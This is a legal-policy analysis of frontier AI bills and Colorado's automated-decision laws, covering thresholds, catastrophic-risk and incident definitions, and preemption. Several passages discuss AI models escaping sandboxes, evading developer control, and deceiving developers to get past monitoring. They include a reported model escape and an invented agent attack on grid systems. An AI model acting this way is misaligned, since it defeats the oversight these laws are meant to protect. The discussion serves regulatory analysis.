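| Laboratory with no product | $0 | $0 | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| Start-up | $40 million | $60 million | $1.2 billion | Frontier developer | Not covered | Large |
| Software company | $600 million | $1.1 billion | $300 million | Large | Large | Frontier developer |
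| Technology giant | $20 billion | $45 billion | $40 billion | Large | Large | Very large |

The July revision works as intended for the start-up. Because the firm has spent heavily and has at least some sales, it goes from having no obligations to having to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. New York's original test would have made all four firms large developers, assuming the software company had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models.

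The software company drops from the large tier to the lightest one. That may be appropriate, since a firm that spends $100 million a year on AI operates well below the scale of the leading laboratories and may have crossed the compute threshold only once. But the July bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53 among the laws this clause targeted. If the clause had displaced SB 53, the company would no longer have owed a safety framework to either California or the federal government. Trahan's revised bill doesn't override stronger state laws, so the company would keep its California duties.

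### The laboratory with no product

The FRONTIER Act now covers a laboratory with no product, but places few duties on it. A laboratory that uses its model only for its own research must report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of the model's weights. It doesn't have to publish a report, because that duty applies when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to somebody else. It also doesn't have to write a framework, hire an auditor, register, or tell the government about the risks of using the model internally.

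If the laboratory does release the model, even free of charge, it must publish a report by the time of release. The report must include any risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework, but only large developers must have one. A developer in the lightest tier could comply by listing the model's languages, intended uses and release date, with little on catastrophic risk.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against the laboratory, because those orders apply to frontier developers of every size, but would first have to learn of the danger. The bill's regular sources of warning are the quarterly reports on internal use and the licensed verifiers, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Both exist only in the upper tiers, so the government would depend on the laboratory's own incident reports, tips from the public, and whatever else officials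 found out.

Under the double test, a developer is large only if it meets the revenue condition *and* the spending condition, so a laboratory that sold nothing could spend $100 billion and stay in the lightest tier. Changing "and" to "or" would move the laboratory out of that tier, but it would also put Airbnb in the very large tier, if Airbnb counted as a frontier developer.

It would be simpler to drop the revenue condition from the large tier. Its only effect is to exempt companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in no more than $50 million. The July revision had just brought these heavily funded laboratories with few sales back into the bill. The sponsors do not explain in their summary why they kept the condition. They may have wanted to protect young companies from audits until they had an income, or it may be left over from the June draft.

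Even the exemption is uncertain, because the bill doesn't define revenue. Suppose the laboratory raised its $3 billion at the start of the 36 months, spent it evenly and earned 4% interest on the unspent money. With an average balance of $1.5 billion, it earned about $60 million a year, or $180 million in total. If interest counts as gross revenue, the laboratory is a large frontier developer. If interest doesn't count, as is usual in the accounts of non-financial companies, the laboratory has no revenue. A one-sentence definition of revenue would settle the question.

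The Under Secretary who would run the scheme couldn't fix the gap by regulation. As with the compute threshold, the Under Secretary could only raise the revenue and spending thresholds, and a higher revenue threshold would exempt more companies.

### Should small firms be spared?

Ripon Advance quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". A release on Capitol Releases describes the bill as protecting start-ups' ability to compete without unnecessary federal regulation. A good argument for this approach is that large companies can absorb compliance costs that would bankrupt a small rival, so a uniform rule can end up protecting the companies it was meant to restrain. If safety frameworks and audits cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 12.5% of the start-up's $40 million in revenue and 0.025%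 of the giant's.

The burden looks much smaller when measured against spending. The start-up spends about $400 million a year on AI development, and $5 million is just over 1% of that. Start-ups in most industries are short of money, but one that has trained a frontier model has already raised a great deal. The argument for exempting small firms will get stronger as the cost of 10^26 operations falls and companies with much less money can reach the threshold, but a spending test would still exempt those companies.

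Opponents of revenue tests argue that catastrophic risk doesn't depend on sales. Thieves can steal a model's weights from a laboratory with no customers, and a model can escape its developer's control before anyone has paid to use it. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, the Office of Rep. Obernolte published a statement in which Representative Erin Houchin, another co-sponsor, said that an advanced AI system had broken "out of its own developer's testing environment" that week. The developer may well have been large, but the escape didn't depend on its revenue. A new laboratory also probably has fewer security staff than Google, so an outside audit might do more good at the new laboratory.

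Revenue partly indicates exposure, because a product with more paying users gives more people the chance to misuse it. That is a better reason to put extra duties on popular products than to exempt unreleased models. On the risks these bills were written for, the opponents have the stronger case. The basic duties should depend only on the model, as they do in the July text, and the heavier ones should depend on spending.

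Revenue would be more useful for setting fines. The FRONTIER Act's general penalty is up to $1 million for each day of a violation, whatever the company's size. Sixty days at the maximum would cost the start-up everything it had earned in three years, while a full year would cost the giant $365 million, less than 2% of its annual revenue. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a laboratory with no sales could still be fined up to €15 million.

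## Defining catastrophic harm and safety incidents

A frontier AI bill has to define the catastrophic harm that covered companies must guard against. Safety frameworks, audits and, in the newest federal bills, the government's power to halt a model all depend on that definition. A second definition lists the safety incidents a company must report. It should include much smaller events, since a warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt, but drafters usually write the two definitions together and base the second partly on the first.

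### The parts of a harm definition

The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and must arise from a single incident with one of three listed causes. The definition also has three exclusions.

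The numerical thresholds exclude ordinary accidents. The dollar figure is harder to apply because it covers only property damage. The bill excludes falls in share value but leaves unclear whether lost business counts, and cyberattacks often cost more in lost business than in broken machines. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies, cost its parent company about $3 billion that year, mostly in response expenses and lost business. A developer's lawyer could argue that little of this was property damage. The definition of "property" also has a grammatical slip, since it lists "does not include the loss of value of equity" among the things the term "includes".

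Because the definition requires a "single incident", the government cannot add up separate harms. If a model commits ten unrelated thefts of $150 million each, the definition doesn't apply, even though the total is $1.5 billion. The bill does not define "incident", so if a model releases a virus that reaches 400 hospitals over six weeks, its developer could count 400 incidents and a regulator could count one.

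"Foreseeable" and "material" limit the definition to dangers that a competent developer could anticipate and that aren't far-fetched, but neither word sets a minimum probability. A developer and a regulator could agree that a model has a one-in-500 chance of killing a hundred people and still disagree about whether that risk is material.

Curl does not discuss these words in his Lawfare article, but he found similar ambiguities in other California AI laws. One requires chatbot developers to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content in conversations with minors, and another requires platforms to label AI-generated content "to the extent technically feasible". Curl argues that courts often judge reasonableness by what the industry already does, which gives companies little reason to do more. The same could happen with foreseeability, because if no laboratory tests for some danger, each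 can say that nobody foresaw it. He also points out that the labelling law does not specify the date for judging feasibility. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap for foreseeability, which matters because users often find within weeks of a release what the testers missed. Curl wants officials to settle such questions in guidance before a law takes effect, and he expects years of conflicting court rulings if they don't.

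"Materially contribute" requires only a fairly loose link between the model and the harm, since the model need not cause the harm alone. New York's legislature wrote a stricter test into the first version of the RAISE Act for harms in which another person came between the developer and the victim. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, the other person's act had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the harm had to be one that better design or security could have prevented or reduced.

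The list of causes probably narrows the definition more than the numbers do. Harm counts only if a frontier model gives certain kinds of help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Suppose hospitals follow a model's bad advice on doses, with a doctor approving each prescription, and 200 patients die. The deaths fall outside the definition because nobody built a weapon and the model neither committed a crime nor evaded anyone's control. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls a similar focus on catastrophe in OpenAI's proposed federal framework defensible and, in principle, easier to administer. That focus was also convenient for OpenAI because it left privacy, fraud and discrimination to other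 laws.

One of the three exclusions is almost redundant. It removes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", but the main definition already requires a material contribution. SB 1047 had a similar clause, and drafters have copied it from bill to bill. The exclusion for lawful federal government activity has more effect because it removes military use from the definition.

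The exclusion for public information conflicts with the list of causes. Under the list, help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", while the exclusion covers information available from a source "other than a foundation model". If one company's chatbot gives anybody the recipe for a nerve agent, a second company could argue that its own chatbot's help is publicly available and therefore doesn't count. The drafters evidently meant to block that argument, because the exclusion does not count chatbots as public sources, but they did not repeat its wording in the list of causes. SB 53 avoids the problem by requiring "expert-level assistance" in the list instead.

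### What changed from one version to the next

| Part | SB 1047, as passed | RAISE Act, as first passed | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
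| Money | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The same | Expert-level help with such a weapon | Help that is not publicly available with such a weapon or a cyber weapon |
| Crimes by a model with little or no supervision | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, and any cyberattack | The same as SB 53 |
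| Other causes | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other harms of comparable severity | None | Evading control | Evading control |

The change from "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk" was mostly one of wording. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act defined an outcome and addressed an "unreasonable risk" of it in their operative provisions, while SB 53 moved the risk into the definition. The change from "at least" to "more than" matters only for a loss of exactly $1 billion, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan reverses it by writing "50+" and "$1B+". The federal drafters also dropped "supervision" from California's phrase "oversight, intervention, or supervision", though it is hard to think of a case where this would change the result.

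Other edits did change coverage. Doubling the dollar figure excluded every attack that causes between $500 million and $1 billion in damage. Removing SB 1047's clause on harms "of comparable severity" made the definition more predictable, but left out causes that legislators had not foreseen. The shorter list of crimes also matters. If a model running a chemical plant by itself acts so recklessly that 120 workers die, New York's original test would cover the deaths because reckless killing is a crime. SB 53 may not cover them, because the killing may not amount to murder or assault.

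The words "or cyber weapon" are the largest federal addition. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs the model step by step, the attack doesn't meet the definition, even if it does $5 billion in damage. The federal text would cover that attack if the model gave help beyond what is publicly available in building a "cyber weapon", a term the bill doesn't define.

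Legislators can also change coverage from one draft to the next. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June discussion draft, unlike the state laws, did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The July text restored the requirement.

### What a company has to report

SB 53 defines four kinds of reportable event, which it calls "critical safety incidents". Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they result in death or bodily injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The last is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

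The FRONTIER Act keeps the same four kinds of incident but no longer requires death or injury for the two that previously did, theft of model weights and loss of control. This is a much bigger change than any edit to the harm definition, because these incidents usually won't injure anyone immediately. The June draft had already removed the requirement, but it left out deception, as the Future of Privacy Forum observed. The July text added deception back.

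SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act listed events such as the theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request. An event counted as a safety incident only if it raised the risk of critical harm, and the RAISE Act required "demonstrable evidence" of the increase. Companies could therefore leave trivial glitches unreported, but they also decided which glitches were trivial.

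Under every version, some or all of the reporting duty depends on the harm definition, so legislators cannot easily separate the two. According to PYMNTS, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a separate bill on incident reporting in the summer of 2026 because he believed it might attract more support from both parties. A drafter who copied the four kinds of incident into such a bill would also have to copy the definition of catastrophic risk, including its exclusions, or two of the four would rely on an undefined term.

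### Two invented incidents

In the first of two invented cases, a company uses an AI agent to check its own software. Without being told to, the agent breaks into an electricity company's control systems and wrecks $700 million worth of transformers. Nobody gets hurt. In the second, a laboratory tests an unreleased model in a closed environment. The model finds a flaw, gets into the laboratory's internal network and reads some files before staff shut it down an hour later. The table is based on the assumption that all four texts cover both developers.

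| Question | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, as first passed | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the grid attack a harm of the defined size? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Must the developer report the attack? | Almost certainly | Probably | Probably not | Probably, as a loss of control |
| Is the escape a harm of the defined size? | No | No | No | No |
| Must the developer report the escape? | Only if it raised the risk of critical harm | Only with demonstrable evidence of a raised risk | Not unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk | Only if it was a "loss of control" |

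Whether the grid attack counts as a safety incident under SB 53 depends on what it means for a risk to materialise. Suppose the agent could easily have destroyed $3 billion worth of equipment, but engineers stopped it at $700 million. A regulator could argue that the attack was a catastrophic risk that had partly materialised. The developer would reply that a risk of losing more than $1 billion materialises only when losses exceed that amount. The developer's reading is more natural, but it exempts near misses, which are the incidents a regulator most needs to hear about. Adding "in whole or in part" after "materialization" would remove the doubt.

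If a criminal directs the agent, SB 1047 would still treat the attack as a critical harm, because it covered models that give "precise instructions" for attacks on critical infrastructure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would probably not have to report the attack, since the model did what its user wanted and the damage was below $1 billion.

### When has a developer lost control?

The FRONTIER Act's entry for loss of control reads, in full, "Loss of control of such model." The bill doesn't define the phrase, so it is unclear whether the laboratory in the second case would have to report the escape within 72 hours.

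There are good textual reasons to think that the federal definition covers loss of control during a test. The federal drafters started from California's wording and removed the injury requirement, so they presumably wanted reports of harmless events. They also exempted deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it, but did not exempt loss of control in the same way. On that reading, though, a laboratory that runs a thousand trials to see how often a model can leave a sandbox (a closed test environment) might have to report every escape.

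A developer could answer that control means the power to stop a model, and that its staff never lost that power. Elsewhere the bill refers to a model "evading control", and courts often presume that different words have different meanings. The bill also does not specify whose control matters, so it is unclear whether a customer whose AI agent deletes the wrong database has lost control of the model. Regulators could receive hundreds of reports of such incidents a day, and would struggle to pick out the serious ones.

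*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, pressed to add language on containment after an OpenAI model escaped that July. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so the wording may change.

Khan found the same difficulty in OpenAI's framework, which mentions loss of control and "severe risk" without defining either, although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk". There is no accepted way to measure loss of control, and the framework leaves the government to develop one later with the companies it would be measuring. This is a stronger objection to a duty to evaluate models than to a duty to report incidents, because a laboratory can usually tell when a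 model has escaped, even if it can't say how likely that was without an agreed method.

Khan compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. That law will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Congress called these incidents "substantial" and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which proposed a definition in 2024. The proposed definition included a substantial loss of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. It exempted break-ins that the system's owner had requested to test its defences. The FRONTIER Act has no such exemption for loss of control. The duty to report under the 2022 law does not begin until the agency issues a final rule. In June 2026, four years after the law passed, Khan wrote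 that the definition was still unsettled.

The FRONTIER Act's rulemaking section requires regulations on what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model and allows regulations on the format of reports, but it gives no express power to define loss of control. The duty that depends on that term would therefore start on time, but each developer would decide what the term meant.

A drafter could avoid both outcomes by putting a plain definition in the statute and letting the agency refine it. Loss of control might mean that a model gained access to systems, networks or copies of its own weights without its developer's authorisation, even if nobody was harmed and the developer later regained control. The definition could exempt attempts that stayed within a test environment. The laboratory would then have to report its model's escape, but the customer would not have to report the deleted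 database.

### California's first year

SB 53's definitions were tested in July 2026, six months after they took effect, when the OpenAI model escaped and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Representative Houchin said in a release from the Office of Rep. Trahan that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under SB 53 it could have, because a loss of control that damages only computers does not meet California's definition, and the deception clause applies only to some escapes. The public learned what had happened because Hugging Face published an account and OpenAI published its own five days later.

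Developers may report more than the law requires, but outsiders can't yet see whether any have. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, does not have to publish its first anonymous summary until 2027. So outsiders know little about how companies interpreted the four kinds of incident in the first year. Enforcement will also require people who can judge a company's account of a technical failure. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

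Other groups doubt that companies will volunteer the information. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause told Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The letter doesn't list the incidents, so readers can't check how much companies withheld. But a law that applies only after someone is injured will miss the most incidents among unreleased models.

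### The case for high numbers, and against

Supporters of high thresholds want duties that companies can predict. In a release on Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Franklin's office said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road". Under a rule against "serious harm", a company would have to guess whether a $20 million fraud was serious, but in most cases it could easily tell whether harm reached a $1 billion threshold.

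Numerical thresholds also limit the government's discretion, which matters more as its powers grow. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, with penalties of up to $10 million a day and criminal liability for wilful violations. A Secretary could misuse that power against a company that had annoyed the president. A court can more easily overturn an order if the Secretary must show a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause. Anthropic defended the narrower test in its leaked draft on similar grounds.

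SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a risk, which can exist before anyone dies. Critics object that a threshold this high may be met only after the harm has occurred, and they have a fair point about the evidence. A Secretary has to justify an order at a hearing, and the easiest way to prove that a model can cause a billion dollars' worth of damage is to point to the damage. Reports of small incidents are the best substitute, so a high threshold for halting a model is much easier to defend in a law that has a low threshold for reporting. SB 53 has a high threshold for most reports and gives no one the power to halt a model.

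High thresholds for catastrophic risk would also affect the FRONTIER Act's test for the largest developers, because harms below the threshold would be left out while benefits of any size would count. Licensed verifiers would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. If a verifier values a life at $13 million, close to the figure that US transport regulators use, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 × $13 million = $1.3 billion, and the model passes easily. If the model would also enable 20 separate cyberattacks costing $700 million each, the verifier would count their $14 billion total as zero, because no single attack is large enough to be a catastrophic risk.

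The definition that controls the Secretary's power is too broad. An order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger, not an event. If a model might foreseeably help somebody kill 60 people next year, the risk is present today, so read literally, "imminent" adds nothing and the Secretary could halt the model now. Judges tend to reject readings that make a word redundant, and would probably require the harm to be close at hand. The drafters could have made this explicit by applying "imminent" to the harm, for example by requiring that it be likely to occur before an ordinary court case could prevent it.

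## Defining the regulated activity

Many AI laws apply to an activity, whatever the size of the model or the company behind it. A landlord's tenant-screening software may keep a family out of a flat even if its model is far too small for any frontier bill to cover. Drafters of such laws have to describe the activity in words because they cannot define it by a number of computing operations. If the activity is making decisions about people, they also have to settle how much the software must contribute to a decision before the law applies.

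### How much influence is enough

The table applies four tests of AI's influence on a decision to a large landlord that uses AI on applications for its flats, assuming each law otherwise covers the landlord. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, and they define substantial replacement as using the output without human involvement. A failed 2025 Colorado bill would have applied some duties only where AI was the "principal basis" for a decision. The other two tests come from laws Colorado enacted in 2024 and 2026.

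| What the software does | California regulations | "Principal basis" | Colorado 2024 | Colorado 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below a score, with nobody checking | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Scores applicants for a manager who reads each file but usually follows the score | Not covered, if the review is real | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Scores applicants for a manager who looks at the score last and rarely changes her mind | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Disputable |
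| Summarises each application for the manager | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |

A low threshold covers software that has little influence on decisions, and companies then send notices that few people read. A high threshold encourages companies to avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. California tries to prevent this by requiring the human reviewer to understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. This helps, but a regulator would still have to find out what the reviewer does in practice.

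Both states' rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes their thresholds as "vastly different", partly because California's rules apply only to businesses that its privacy law already covers.

### Colorado's first attempt

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) set its coverage through three linked definitions. A "high-risk" system made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, someone got a job, a loan, housing, insurance, schooling, health care, legal help or an essential government service. A substantial factor was anything generated by AI that assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome".

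To count as "substantial" under this definition, something had only to assist with the decision and be capable of affecting it, which is less than the word usually suggests. The next paragraph added that the term included any AI-generated content about a consumer that was used as a basis for the decision. An employer whose recruiter relied on a chatbot's summary of a CV was therefore probably using a high-risk system, and would have needed a risk-management programme and a yearly impact assessment unless an exemption applied.

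The list of exempt technologies should have narrowed the definition of a high-risk system but did not. It named 18 kinds, including calculators, spell-checkers, spreadsheets and some chatbots, but exempted them "unless" they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one, which was the same test that made a system high-risk. The list therefore exempted only technologies that the definition already excluded. People who read only the list may have been wrongly reassured.

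The law's central duty was to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination", which meant "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on grounds such as race, age or disability. "Unlawful" can be read in two ways. If it referred to existing discrimination law, the act created no new kind of discrimination and only required companies to guard against existing kinds. If it didn't, companies could also have had to guard against unequal results that no other statute forbade. The first reading seems grammatically better to me, but a compliance department would have had to plan for both.

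### Two years of failed repairs

When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill on 17 May 2024, his main reservation was that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Connecticut's SB 2, the model for the Colorado bill, died after Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, according to IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act*.

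The first serious attempt at repair was the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), from the same lead sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez. It would have settled the meaning of "unlawful" by defining algorithmic discrimination as a violation of anti-discrimination law, naming six statutes as examples. It would also have dropped the duty of reasonable care but kept impact assessments. The test for AI's influence on a decision would have varied by duty, with "substantial factor" for most duties and "principal basis" for some. This was sensible because a notice costs much less than an assessment and can reasonably be required where AI has less influence.

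But the 2025 bill kept the circular exemption and extended the circularity to more systems. The 2024 law had exempted systems intended for a "narrow procedural task" without an "unless" clause. The bill moved those systems into the list that had an "unless" clause, so they too would have been exempt only if the law already didn't cover them.

The bill failed. Several competing bills also died in a special session that August, and legislators agreed only to move the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis set up a working group in October, according to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. The group published its proposal in March 2026. The file is marked "Version: KILO", which would make it the eleventh draft if the group lettered them from Alpha.

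Pressure grew in April, when Elon Musk's AI company xAI asked a federal court to block the 2024 law, mainly on free-speech grounds. The US Department of Justice moved to join the case with an equal-protection argument. Alston & Bird (2026) report that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to hold off enforcement. The court's order also covered any replacement passed in that session. The legislature passed SB 26-189 on 12 May by large majorities, and Polis signed it two days later. Rodriguez said of his 2024 law, "It was pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

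### The old and new definitions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "artificial intelligence system" and regulates "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT.

| Element | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | Technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person |
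| Influence | "Substantial factor": assists the decision and could alter the outcome | "Materially influence": a more than minimal factor that affects the outcome |
| Decisions | Eight fields | Seven fields, without legal services, and nine exclusions |
| People | Colorado residents | Also employees, and anyone assessed for an opportunity in Colorado |
| Exempt technologies | 18, subject to the circular "unless" clause | 14, without that clause, plus certain summarising tools and chatbots |
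| Algorithmic discrimination | Defined, with a duty of care | Not mentioned |

The new law is narrower overall, but not in every respect. A credit formula that a bank wrote by hand in 1990 uses computation but arguably infers nothing, so it fits the new definition of the technology better than the old one. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that the new law protects some people who live outside Colorado. Alston & Bird, another law firm, notes that it has no exemption for small businesses that use the technology.

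The biggest change in the definitions is that an output must now affect a decision, whereas before it only had to be capable of altering one. The new test is closer to what most people mean by influence, but harder to apply to one person. Suppose 200 people apply for a flat, the software ranks an applicant 150th, and the manager would have rejected her anyway. The landlord could say that the ranking didn't affect the outcome, so it owes her no explanation. She could reply that the definition covers affecting an outcome "including by" ranking or scoring, and the software ranked her. Both readings are plausible. The landlord must also give notice before it uses the system, when it can't yet know whether the output will affect a decision. A general notice posted where people apply satisfies that duty, so a cautious landlord will tell everyone.

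### New mistakes in the new law

Shook, Hardy & Bacon write that the legislature adopted the working group's proposal "nearly verbatim". Some of the small differences matter, as do some of the errors the legislature left unchanged.

Colorado's enacted law on automated decision-making contains a circular definition. It excludes routine decisions from "consequential decision" if they do not "materially influence" a person's eligibility, but its definition of "materially influence" refers to a "consequential decision". A reader therefore has to know which decisions are consequential before applying the exclusion. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) had this problem in only one exclusion, because its exclusions mostly used "materially affect" in the ordinary sense. The bill replaced that phrase with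 "materially influence", probably for consistency, and the enacted law has the problem in four exclusions. This will probably cause few problems in practice, because the definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", and a court can give the words their ordinary meaning.

A wrong cross-reference may have delayed the attorney general's power to make rules clarifying "materially influence", the law's most important phrase. The working group's draft put that power in section 6-1-1706(6). The enacted law puts it in subsection (5) and uses subsection (6) for joining extra parties to a lawsuit, but the clause that brings a few provisions into force early still lists 1706(6). Read literally, the rule about lawsuits took effect in May 2026, and the power to clarify the phrase does not start until January 2027. The version that the Colorado General Assembly first printed had no such clause,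 so the mistake came in with a later amendment. Checking only that every cited subsection existed would not have caught it. The attorney general can argue that his powers over notices and human review did start early and that both depend on what "materially influence" means.

Other slips are in the exemptions:

- The law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information "for human review of administrative processing". The "of" is probably a mistake for "or". As written, the exemption may not cover a summary of a tenancy application, although a separate exclusion probably does.
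- The working group exempted "calculators, databases, and spreadsheets that require human analysis" and don't use machine learning. Those conditions could have applied to all three. The bill put each technology on its own line and left the conditions with spreadsheets, so a database that uses machine learning is now exempt on its face. A vendor of applicant-tracking software might well call its product a database.
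- Hospitals and other bodies under the federal health-privacy law are exempt from most of the act, including its definitions section. They must still tell patients about their use of "a covered ADMT", a term defined only in that section, and of "advanced technologies", which Shook, Hardy & Bacon note the law never defines.

The introduced bill limited a developer's liability to decisions that led to a violation of "other law", but the legislature restored the working group's phrase, "existing law", in the enacted text. If Colorado bans a new form of discrimination in 2028, a developer could argue that the ban wasn't existing law when the act passed, an argument that "other law" would have avoided.

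### Repair or reversal?

Business lawyers mostly welcomed the result. Shook, Hardy & Bacon describe the new law as "business-friendly" and say that it replaces vague standards with clearer duties, but warn that it "isn't a technical cleanup". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, also considers the change substantial, but dislikes it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says that the new law removed the duty of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. EPIC also objects that the law exempts many industries likely to use these systems and does not let individuals sue. The 2024 law did not let individuals sue either.

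The legislature could have repaired the definitions without reducing the duties. Neither "materially influence" nor the tidier list of exemptions required it to abolish impact assessments. A company using AI to reject job applicants falls clearly within both laws' definitions, but it has far less to do under the new one. Only two of the six main duties that Shook, Hardy & Bacon list under the old law remain, sharing information with the businesses that use a system and notifying consumers, and both are lighter.

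The best argument for calling this a repair is that it removed a vague standard, the duty to use "reasonable care" against a contested kind of discrimination. But under the 2024 law, a company that did the required paperwork was already presumed to have used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. Companies disliked the paperwork, which is a fair objection to the policy but not to the definition.

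The lawsuit gave legislators another reason to delete the term. EPIC expects that removing the provisions xAI had attacked may make some or all of the company's claims moot. The rewrite was therefore mostly a reversal of policy. It also made one real repair to the exemptions, changed the influence test in a way that was part reversal and part repair, and introduced a few new errors. Consumers gained some protections, including a right to "meaningful" review, where commercially reasonable, by a trained person with power to change the decision. Discrimination remains illegal under older statutes, but companies no longer have to look for it before somebody complains.

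### A definition the attorney general has to finish

The legislature left the threshold for "materially influence" to be settled later. The attorney general may issue presumptions, examples and "objective indicators" for the phrase, and must issue rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. For this and other work under the act, legislators gave his department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

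葉 (2026) reported in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that Weiser's first proposal, on 11 August 2026, offered a low and a high threshold for when a factor is more than minimal. An October draft included a presumption of material influence. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the presumption should be narrower and that companies should get at least twelve months after the final rules. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that does not bind his successor. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

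The 2024 dispute over how much influence is enough to trigger regulation has moved from Colorado's legislature to a rule-making. This is reasonable, because an agency can work through examples that a statute can't. But businesses will learn the answer only weeks before they have to comply, two and a half years after Colorado first tried to define it.

### When a vague activity displaces state law

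In a preemption clause, the definition of an activity determines which state laws a federal law displaces. An overly broad definition in such a clause removes duties instead of adding them. States also cannot count on courts to resolve doubts in their favour, because the Supreme Court decided in 2016 that it would not presume against preemption where Congress has written an express preemption clause.

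Bullock compares the preemption wording of the June 2026 discussion draft, "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, with two older formulas. A clause preempting state laws "relating to" a subject covers any state law connected to that subject. The federal law on spam email preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a court can largely go by the state law's text. "Specifically regulating" is narrower than "relating to" and, he argues, broader than "expressly", because a court would probably look at what a state law does in practice.

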